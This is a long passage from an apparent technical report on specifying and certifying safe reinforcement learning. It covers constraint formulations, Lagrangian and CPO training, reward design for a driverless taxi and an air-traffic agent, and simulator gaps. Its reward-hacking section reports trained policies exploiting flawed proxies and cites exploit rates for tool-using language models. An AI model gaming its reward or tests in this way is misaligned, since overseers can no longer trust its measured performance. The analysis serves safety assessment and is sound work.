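Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks with a permitted violation rate of 2 per cent, training 30 policies on each. The average violation rates were 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 per cent, and between 87 and 100 per cent of the policies on each task stayed within the limit. The method's caution reduced reward. In the first task, a four-legged robot with a limited battery received a return of 81, compared with 203 for a rival method that exceeded the limit in 3 per cent of episodes.

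The same experiment shows why extrapolation is risky. A normal distribution with the mean and variance of the robot's costs predicts a violation rate of around one in a billion, the sort of figure aviation engineers want, but the actual rate was about one in 500.

### Limits at every step and rules over time

A per-step limit suits quantities such as speed, force or distance, with a value the system should never pass. The limit has to hold with probability 1 ("almost surely"). Limiting the expected cost at each step is not enough, because B's expected cost at any step is only 0.25.

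A system can be within its limit now and still be certain to exceed it later. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, ten metres from a wall, has not hit the wall yet but cannot stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, the states from which the policy will continue to satisfy them. The feasible set depends on the policy, so retraining can shrink it even if the limit stays the same.

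Some rules concern the order of events and cannot be written as a limit on a total. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its main operators are $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually"). A satellite's designers might write $\mathbf{G}(\text{battery low} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{panels face the Sun})$, meaning that whenever the battery is low, the panels eventually face the Sun. Because $\mathbf{F}$ sets no deadline, a satellite that turned its panels to the Sun a year later would comply. A requirement for a real system therefore needs a time limit. It also needs a minimum probability of being met, because a formula is either true or false of each run, and a policy may satisfy it in some runs but not others.

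### Converting one constraint into another

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. It does not analyse CVaR, and it mentions temporal logic but leaves it out of the theorems. In the survey's terms, one problem can be transformed into another if exactly the same policies satisfy both. One problem is a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

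Their simplest conversion turns a limit on time spent in unsafe states into a CMDP, by charging a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. With no discounting, the same CMDP is a conservative approximation of a chance constraint, because

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, on average, guarantees that at most 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation, but it may be far stricter than necessary. A policy that spends 50 steps in an unsafe state once in every 1,000 episodes averages 0.05 unsafe steps per episode and exceeds the budget, although only 0.1 per cent of its episodes contain a violation.

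A limit on the total can also become a limit at every step if the per-step threshold is whatever remains of the budget:

$$\eta_t = \gamma^{-t}\left(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k\right)$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui show that two per-step problems with changing thresholds are general enough to cover most of the other formulations. One covers formulations based on averages, and the other covers those that must hold almost surely. Their argument converts a total budget into a limit on the next step. For example, with a budget of 25, no discounting and 20 already used, the next step's cost can be at most 5. These thresholds are useful inside an algorithm, but an engineer could not write them into a specification beforehand as fixed limits, because they depend on what has happened so far or, for averages, on the policy itself.

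Policy B shows that a positive budget for average cost cannot be converted into a guarantee about every episode. A budget of zero is the exception when costs are never negative, because an average cost of zero then means that unsafe events have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) makes this point in arguing for a zero budget.

### Solving a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier

The usual way to solve a CMDP is with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. The problem becomes

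$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

Training starts with some value of $\lambda$, often zero. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, which gives an estimate of its average cost. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Then it updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

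where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. With a budget of 25, a learning rate of 0.01 and an average cost of 65, the price rises from 0 to 0.4. If the next batch averages 45, it rises to 0.6. If a later batch averages 15, it falls to 0.5. When training goes well, the price settles at a level where the policy just meets its budget, or at zero if the budget makes no difference.

Early policies can exceed the safety limit because the penalty weight rises only after a violation. The policy can also change faster than the weight. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. The robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th iteration, and then its violations rose sharply. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could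 greatly reduce their reward.

Sampling is also a problem because about 37 per cent of 100-episode batches from policy B contain no bad episode. After such a batch, the measured cost is zero, and the algorithm lowers the penalty weight.

Solvers may exceed the cost budget even at the end of training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports tests of two CMDP solvers with a cost of 1 for a fall and a budget of 0.05, which allows a fall in at most 5 per cent of episodes. Both solvers met the budget on a simulated robot that seldom falls. Both exceeded it on two four-legged robots, with a final cost of up to 19 times the budget, which would mean a fall in nearly every episode.

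### What constrained policy optimisation changes

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, computes a new Lagrange multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. It uses episodes from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect both return and cost. It then looks for the change that most improves return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, inside a trust region. If no change satisfies both conditions, the algorithm reduces cost without regard to reward.

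In the experiments, CPO kept cost close to the limit in all the environments, with far less overshoot than the standard Lagrangian method. The theoretical guarantee is much looser than these results suggest. If the trust region has size $\delta$, the new policy's expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C$ were just 0.1, the theorem would allow an expected cost of 165 against a budget of 25. The bound also assumes exact estimates, which no finite batch can provide, and it still concerns an average.

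### Claims of safety throughout training

Three recent methods have safety theorems that apply to every episode of learning on the real system. All three start from prior knowledge, because without it an agent cannot identify a safe first action.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on recorded episodes, with a reward target and a cost target as extra inputs. Once the policy is running on the real system, the method adjusts only these targets, starting from a pair known to be safe. The theory assumes that actions have nearly deterministic effects and that a statistical model accurately predicts how the targets affect real costs. On nine simulated tasks with a cost budget of 20, it was the only one of seven methods whose average cost was within budget on every task. According to the paper, a small number of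 unsafe deployments may still occur.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that they assume is safe under every plausible model of the system. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. The proof also assumes random disturbances of a known type and known limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can vary.

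In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample many possible models of the system and accept a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the real system. On two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within budget throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not. The team also trained a small race car to drive around a stack of tyres, and it stayed within budget in three runs. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it because the car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the proof.

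All three theorems limit expected cost, with a stated level of confidence. Policy B has an expected cost of exactly 25, so it would satisfy the limit in any of them. Here, "safe with 99 per cent probability" means 99 per cent confidence that the average cost is within budget, not that 99 per cent of episodes are free of accidents. Vignola and colleagues call limits on individual states an important direction for future work.

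*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends this type of guarantee to chance constraints. If the starting policy is safe, any constraint violation during training stays below a bound made up of estimation bias and sampling error. More episodes reduce the sampling error but not the bias. The confidence falls with every update. If each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the guarantee, the total confidence is at least 90 per cent after 1,000 updates, and the theorem guarantees nothing after 10,000. By their formula, an error term of 0.01 at that confidence would take at least 212,000 episodes per update. Policies trained with the method in simulation worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but Mestres and colleagues say the practical version does not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

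Other strong claims apply only to part of the process. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) aims for safety at all times instead of on average, but its guarantee begins once training has converged. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, yet its proof allows unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase. Total violation stops growing after that phase, which is valuable in a simulator but does not protect people who are nearby during the phase itself.

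Stricter guarantees also require more data and can reduce reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares a final policy that may exceed its budget slightly with one that may not exceed it at all. For small problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed grows as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ in the first case and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ in the second, where $\zeta$ measures how much room the constraint leaves. With 100 steps and $\zeta = 10$, the second expression is 100 times larger. In the experiments of *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), a larger safety margin suppressed violations during learning but made the agent too cautious to earn much of the available reward.

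### What a usable requirement must state

A developer filling in the template from the previous section should first state the constrained quantity and its threshold, in physical units where possible. "Cost below 25" means nothing until someone defines the cost, and that definition can reverse the ranking of policies A and B.

The time span a requirement covers matters just as much. A 1 per cent chance of failure per episode becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the requirement applies to each step, each manoeuvre, each hour or a whole mission. If the requirement limits a discounted total, late accidents may add little to it.

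A safety requirement needs one figure for the acceptable probability of failure and another for how confident the assessor must be that the policy does not exceed it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fixed policy fails in less than 1 per cent of episodes, a developer needs 299 independent test episodes without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 episodes, the developer needs 2,995.

Finally, the requirement must specify whether it applies in training, in deployment or in both. With a confidence level and a phase added, the earlier satellite example might read: "In service, the probability that the rotation rate exceeds 5 degrees a second at any time during a manoeuvre is at most 1 in 1,000, shown with 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to any training on the satellite itself."

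The developer can train with a different constraint from the one the assessor tests. For example, a policy trained under a CVaR or Cantelli constraint may pass a chance-constraint test with a margin. Whichever constraint the developer uses, the system still needs enforcement at run time, because, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, a policy trained under constraints may still propose unsafe actions.

### Who sets the threshold

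*SB-TRPO* argues against positive budgets because they contain an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". By its figures, the violation level algorithms need to make progress is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on some others. A developer who chose budgets to make training work would therefore tolerate very different amounts of harm for reasons unrelated to harm.

*SB-TRPO*'s alternative, a budget of zero, suits events that designers can physically rule out, but it is a poor general rule. Many models, including those in two of the proofs above, allow random disturbances of any size, so some chance of failure always remains. A finite number of tests also cannot show that a failure rate is zero.

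*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents a method for learning both the cost function and the threshold from people's preferences when nobody has specified either. This may help when harm is hard to define. But because the threshold is learned during training, an assessor has no independent figure to test the policy against.

A better basis is the loss that the people affected will accept, which is also where Koopman and Widen's definition of acceptable safety starts. Suppose a satellite's owner accepts a 1 per cent chance of losing it through tumbling during a mission of 1,000 manoeuvres, and engineers expect one tumble in ten to cause its loss. The probability of a tumble must then be no more than about 1 in 10,000 per manoeuvre. The sample requirement's figure of 1 in 1,000 would be too weak, because it would allow nearly a 10 per cent chance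 of losing the satellite. Demonstrating the stricter figure at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 test manoeuvres without a tumble.

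## Specifying and documenting the reward

The reward determines what a policy does within the limits set by its constraints. The reward function is the closest thing in RL to a behavioural specification. People usually write it, often in a few lines, so a certifier who learns little from reading the network's weights can still read the reward function and ask whether it describes the right behaviour.

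A high return does not show that a system meets its safety requirements, and designers cannot copy a suitable reward from a safety standard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines safety in a form that designers can apply to a reward function.

### The price of a collision

Suppose a driverless taxi receives 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 20 points in a collision, which ends the trip. On a 10-kilometre trip, a safe arrival earns 100 points. A crash halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked, which earns nothing.

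Raising the penalty to 1,000 points corrects the order, since the crash now scores −950. But a policy that crashes on some trips can still score better than staying parked. If it completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, it breaks even when

$$100p - 950(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p \approx 0.905$, or 9.5 completed trips for every crash. Counting the unfinished trip, that is one collision per 100 kilometres. There is a quicker way to get the same figure: the taxi earns 10 points per kilometre, so a 1,000-point penalty cancels out 100 kilometres of driving. If the public will accept at most one collision per million kilometres, the penalty has to be at least 10 million points.

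Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Even the strictest would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by the team's rough estimate. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

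Designers have a reason to keep penalties small, because an agent that still drives badly may respond to a large one by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

These figures leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as part of the learning method rather than the task. During training, however, discounting shrinks later penalties and costs, and the length of a time step determines how soon it does so. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1,000-point collision penalty 300 steps ahead counts as only 49 points, so an immediate bonus of 50 points would outweigh it. Those 300 steps take five minutes at one decision per second, but only 30 seconds at ten per second. An assessor therefore needs the discount factor and the length of a time step as well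 as the reward formula. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

A fixed penalty for contact does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable margin. Some designers increase the penalty with impact speed, and others start applying it before contact, as the time to collision gets shorter.

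### A penalty, a cost or a rule

When the reward includes a penalty for harm, the agent can still gain by causing harm if the task reward it earns by doing so exceeds the penalty. The penalty's effect also depends on the other terms in the reward. If the taxi company doubles the reward for progress and leaves the collision penalty unchanged, half as much progress is enough to offset a collision.

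A separate cost signal with a budget avoids this problem, because a limit of one collision per million kilometres stays the same however much reward the company assigns to progress. The budget still limits only an average, whereas a hard rule blocks the action itself, regardless of the reward.

A rule is also easier to check when it is kept separate from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2020) describes a taxi whose reward depends on which passengers it has already served. The risk of a collision does not depend on this history, so the safety model can omit it. In the paper's experiments, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones, which made automatic checking practical. Such a rule does need a model of how the system and its surroundings behave. For minor harms such as tyre wear, a penalty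 is usually enough, provided that someone has worked out how large it should be.

### Reward shaping

If the only reward comes at the end of a long trip, an untrained agent has very little to learn from. Designers often supplement this true reward with rewards for behaviour that usually helps, a practice known as reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for steering straight. A shaping reward can be wrong in a particular case. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

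Ng, Harada and Russell gave the standard condition for harmless shaping in 1999. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

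For example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination in metres, with no discounting. The taxi gains 10 points by driving 10 metres closer and loses 10 by driving back, so driving in circles gains it no points overall. If the designer rewarded driving closer but forgot to subtract points for driving away, the taxi could collect points indefinitely by driving in circles.

A reviewer can easily check the condition if the applicant lists the true reward and the shaping separately. Among the papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was shaping. The condition keeps shaping from changing the best policy, but training may not find that policy, and any mistake in the true reward remains.

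### Reward hacking

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies fault in an agent that has correctly optimised a flawed objective.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the reward function used in training, called the proxy, with the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

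$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe to optimise, since no gain on the proxy lowers the true score. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are truly worth twice as much.

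Their main theorem states that if the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. When small changes to those frequencies are possible in every direction, some change raises one sum and lowers the other, except in the two cases above. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help.

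For a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight choices of rooms, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist, but the designer still has to find one. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never encounter the policies that make it so. A certifier therefore can't reasonably demand an unhackable reward, but can demand evidence about the trained policy.

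*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is easier to test. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under an existing base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The table gives the median true reward in three simulated tasks. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands, and higher is better.

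| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the autonomous cars blocked a slip road. Cars already on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists three terms for each reward function, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The functions differ only in one term, which is speed in the proxy and commuting time in the true reward. Many reviewers would probably have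 approved the proxy from its written definition.

Comparing individual actions can also miss the problem. *Correlated Proxies* describes an insulin policy that tended to choose doses only slightly different from the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tried to correct the same proxies in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A simulated judge compared runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy, and their method learned a correction to the reward from the judge's preferences. Policies trained on the corrected rewards outperformed the reference policy in every task. But when the team trained a new insulin policy for much longer than they had during the repair, its performance eventually deteriorated. A reward function that works at one length of training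 may fail at another, so the specification should state the length.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a more recent case from simulated traffic, in which an early version of the model achieved an inflated score for speed control because 76 per cent of the vehicles had stalled. The vehicles' average speed was 61 per cent of the speed in recorded traffic, compared with 95 per cent for the final version. The score alone did not reveal the problem, which showed up in direct measurements of movement that did not use the reward.

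### Rules that depend on history

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so it cannot express some rules about the order or timing of events. Suppose the satellite rule from the previous section had a deadline, so that the panels must face the Sun within ten minutes of the battery running low. Two satellites can have identical readings even if one has had a low battery for a minute and the other for eleven. The reward function returns the same number for both, but only the second has broken the rule. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Hahn and others that adjusting rewards is not generally sufficient to capture temporal-logic constraints.

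Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, supply the missing memory. A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and gives rewards when it moves between its own states. For the satellite, it would start in "normal" and begin counting seconds when the battery ran low. It would return to "normal" once the panels faced the Sun, or move to "violated" and impose a penalty if 600 seconds passed first. The policy receives the machine's state along with the usual readings, so the next state and reward again depend only on the current state and action. An engineer can also test every transition in the machine before training starts.

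A reward machine does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule, because the agent can still gain by breaking it and accepting the penalty. Discounting can also lead the agent to prefer a less reliable route. Suppose the machine gives 1 point for completing a task in the right order and the discount factor is 0.99. A route that takes 10 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.81 points, while a route that takes 100 steps and always succeeds is worth 0.37. The agent would learn the shorter route, even though the longer one better meets a requirement on the probability of compliance.

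### An air traffic control agent

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides en route air traffic control in the UK. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of its work, describes an agent that recommends turns and altitude changes. The agent learned in a simulation of London airspace based on data from more than 20 million flights. Its reward has three terms: one for keeping aircraft close to their planned routes, one for keeping them safely apart, and one that discourages excessive or oscillating instructions.

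Each term is sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each instruction and 100 for a loss of separation (these weights are invented). Ignoring the route term, an instruction then raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of losing separation by more than 1 percentage point. Human controllers would presumably act on a much smaller risk. According to the case study, an unnecessarily aggressive turn may also result from the weights rather than the traffic at that moment.

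The case study also discusses whether an authority could be satisfied that the reward encodes the right priorities. If the designers gave too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent would be consistently wrong in that situation, and methods for explaining individual recommendations might not expose the error. For a supervised trial, which is still hypothetical, the case study calls for a traceable reason for the reward function and its weights, version control of the policy, and a record that the team keeps up to date throughout the trial.

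NATS also has a test that does not depend on the reward, in which certified assessors can grade an agent in simulated exercises against the competency standards for human trainees. The case study is inconsistent about whether this agent has taken the test. It reports a completed qualification in one place but elsewhere raises the question of whether the agent should be assessed this way.

### What a reward requirement could contain

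A requirement could start with the complete reward formula and its units and weights, along with the discount factor, the time step, the conditions that end an episode and the length of training. The applicant should list any shaping terms separately, with their potential function. For each harm that the formula penalises, the applicant should state how much benefit the formula treats as offsetting one occurrence, in ordinary units such as kilometres per collision, and compare this trade-off with the risk that the people affected will accept.

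Each term and each later change also need a reason. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. This can tailor the reward to one algorithm and one set of test conditions. Knox and colleagues accept such changes to a true reward only when the observed behaviour has improved the designers' understanding of what they want. A change in *RL-STPA* (2026) is easier to justify. A hazard analysis showed that an agent did not always keep the minimum distance from obstacles, so the team added a penalty for coming too close. A change history could record the observation, the hazard, the new term and the results of retesting.

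The applicant should also list known ways to game the reward and the tests for each. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting what counts as an exploit, how many independent runs the testers made, whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after the testers closed the loophole. Exploit rates measured on one system are weak evidence about another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested language models that use software tools, found rates from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The related DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same RL training, had a rate of 0.6 per cent.

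The most important evidence comes from tests that do not use the reward. For the taxi, these tests would measure collisions per kilometre, near misses, time spent stationary and delays to other road users. Someone other than the reward's designer should choose at least some of them, since a designer who forgot a hazard in the reward may also forget it in the tests.

### Reward reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that covers much of this. Its six sections describe the system's details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Developers explain how they engineered the reward and scaled its terms, which measures they monitor but left out of the reward, and what reward hacking has already occurred in the field. A changelog records each update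 and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents reward reports as a way to keep assessing a system after its release, which a document written once cannot do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) names certification for particular domains as the long-term goal, but acknowledges that the reports would probably have to be standardised first.

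Using such a report for certification would take substantial work. Its questions are open-ended and have no pass mark. One question, for example, is which safety standards the system must meet, but there is no required minimum. A developer could answer every question candidly about a reward function that gives a higher reward for crashing than for parking. The developer also writes the report, so an independent assessor would have to check it. The report's list of known failures would also omit any that haven't been discovered yet.

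Gilbert and colleagues intend the report to be updated as the system changes, whereas a certificate normally applies to a fixed version. The report's maintenance section could help reconcile the two, because developers use it to name the events that would require a new review, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold. A certification standard could also require a new review after any change to the reward's weights, since even a small change can produce a different policy.

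## Simulators and the evidence they can give

A policy learns mostly or entirely from experience that a simulator generates. Engineers often use the same simulator to test whether the policy is good enough to approve, but such a test cannot reveal the simulator's errors. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting inaccuracies in the model. For example, if a programming error gives a simulated drone extra lift near walls, training will favour flying close to walls, and a test in the same simulator will confirm that this works. The real drone will do the same without the extra lift. A simulator can also mislead by leaving something out, such as the errors in InnoCube's wheel-speed estimates at low speeds.

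### Where simulators differ from reality

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish differences between the simulated and real environments from the resulting difference in a policy's expected return:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

A robust policy may do well despite large differences between the environments. For approval, this formula should use the quantity that the safety requirement limits, such as the probability of a collision, instead of the return, because two environments can give the same return but different numbers of collisions.

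Many of the differences between simulation and reality are in the dynamics. Real materials deform under pressure and friction varies with speed, but simulators use simplified contact models to save computing time, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. Few simulators model the battery. A real battery's voltage drops under heavy load, and the motors then deliver less torque than they did in simulation.

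Simulated sensors often have random noise of a fixed size. Real sensor errors depend on temperature, light and motion, and they can persist from one reading to the next. A policy can average out independent errors over several readings, but not an error that stays the same.

Delays matter most in fast manoeuvres. Most simulators treat motors as responding instantly, but real motors lag behind their commands and real networks lose messages. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 2 metres during a 0.1-second delay.

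Other agents are harder to model than machinery. Simulated people usually follow predefined movements with a few basic reactions, and a policy may learn to rely on this behavior. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step back, a policy can learn to drive at them. Rare events are also hard to simulate, because a simulator produces only the kinds of events its builders included, and there may be few real recordings to check the simulated events against.

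Aljalbout and colleagues describe two ways to measure the overall mismatch between simulation and reality. Offline replay feeds the actions from a real recording into the simulator and compares the simulated states with the recorded ones. It takes little effort, but it tests the simulator only along the recorded path. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient compares how several policies score in simulation and in reality. It shows whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, which helps a developer choose between them. A certifier also needs to know whether the simulated scores match the real ones, which the coefficient does not measure. Three policies with success rates of 90, 95 and 99 per cent in simulation and 50, 55 and 59 per cent in reality have a perfect correlation of 1, even though the simulator overstates each rate by 40 percentage points.

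### Measuring, randomising and testing in stages

Developers can reduce the gap through system identification, which means measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match. They can also use domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different parameters. Djebko and colleagues varied InnoCube's moments of inertia in this way.

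*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two methods on a pendulum. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real system, and its pendulum was twice as heavy and 1.5 times as long as the developer's initial guess. The table gives the average return on this second simulator, where values closer to zero are better.

| How the policy was trained | Average return |
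|---|---|
| Initial guess, no measurements | −771 |
| Randomised over the whole plausible range, no measurements | −749 |
| Parameters estimated from 5 measured runs | about −420 |
| Parameters estimated from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Parameters estimated from 50 measured runs | −337 |

Randomising over the whole range barely helped, even though the range included the true values. Once measurements were available, randomising by up to 50 per cent around the estimate lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Rizvi and Tomar conclude that developers should measure what they can and randomise what remains uncertain. The experiment's design favoured measurement because only two parameters were unknown and the training simulator used exactly the right equations. If a real machine has friction or delays that the simulator leaves out, no choice of mass and length would make the simulator correct.

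Domain randomisation has had successes. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an object detector that learned only from synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. But the choice of what to vary makes a large difference. *Fail2Progress* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot handling several objects succeeded 48 per cent of the time with domain randomisation and 86 per cent of the time with simulated training data aimed at its observed failures.

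The theory gives a certifier little to rely on. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the gap for uniform randomisation that grows as $N^3 \log N$ with the number of candidate simulators $N$, so doubling the number makes the bound more than eight times looser. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), all known bounds of this kind require a finite set of actions. They would therefore not apply to InnoCube, whose torque commands can take any value within a range.

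Real tests are therefore necessary, and developers can introduce them in stages. In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and computes actions, but the existing controller stays in control. This exposes unrealistic sensor models at no risk. It reveals less about the policy's long-term behaviour, because the existing controller determines which states come next. The policy can then take control at low speed or for short periods, as InnoCube's did for up to 15 minutes at a time. Aljalbout and colleagues note that slow movement makes a robot less sensitive to modelling errors and delays. For the same reason, good results at low speed are weak evidence that the policy will work at high speed. The last step in their recipe is to adjust the simulator using the real results and retrain, which produces a new policy that must also be tested.

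### Applying dataset requirements to a simulator

Safety guidance for supervised learning includes checking whether a dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* applies the same four properties to RL by treating the simulator as the source of the data. The last column of the table lists a suggested check for each property on a satellite like InnoCube.

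| Property | Example for a dataset | Meaning for a simulator | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The training photographs come from the camera model in service | Simulated observations match those the deployed policy will receive | Compare simulated and real wheel-speed readings, including their errors |
| Accuracy | Three experts check each skin-lesion image | The simulated dynamics match the real ones | Replay recorded torque commands and compare the rotation |
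| Balance | A weather dataset has similar numbers of samples from every month | Training explores widely and revisits states where appropriate | Count how often training reached each range of rotation rates |
| Completeness | A security camera's dataset includes day and night | The simulator covers the operating environment | List the declared conditions that the simulator cannot produce |

Unlike the other three, balance depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A policy that learns to turn slowly will generate little experience of fast rotation, even if the simulator models fast rotation perfectly. Developers therefore need to check balance again after every training run.

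### The operational design domain

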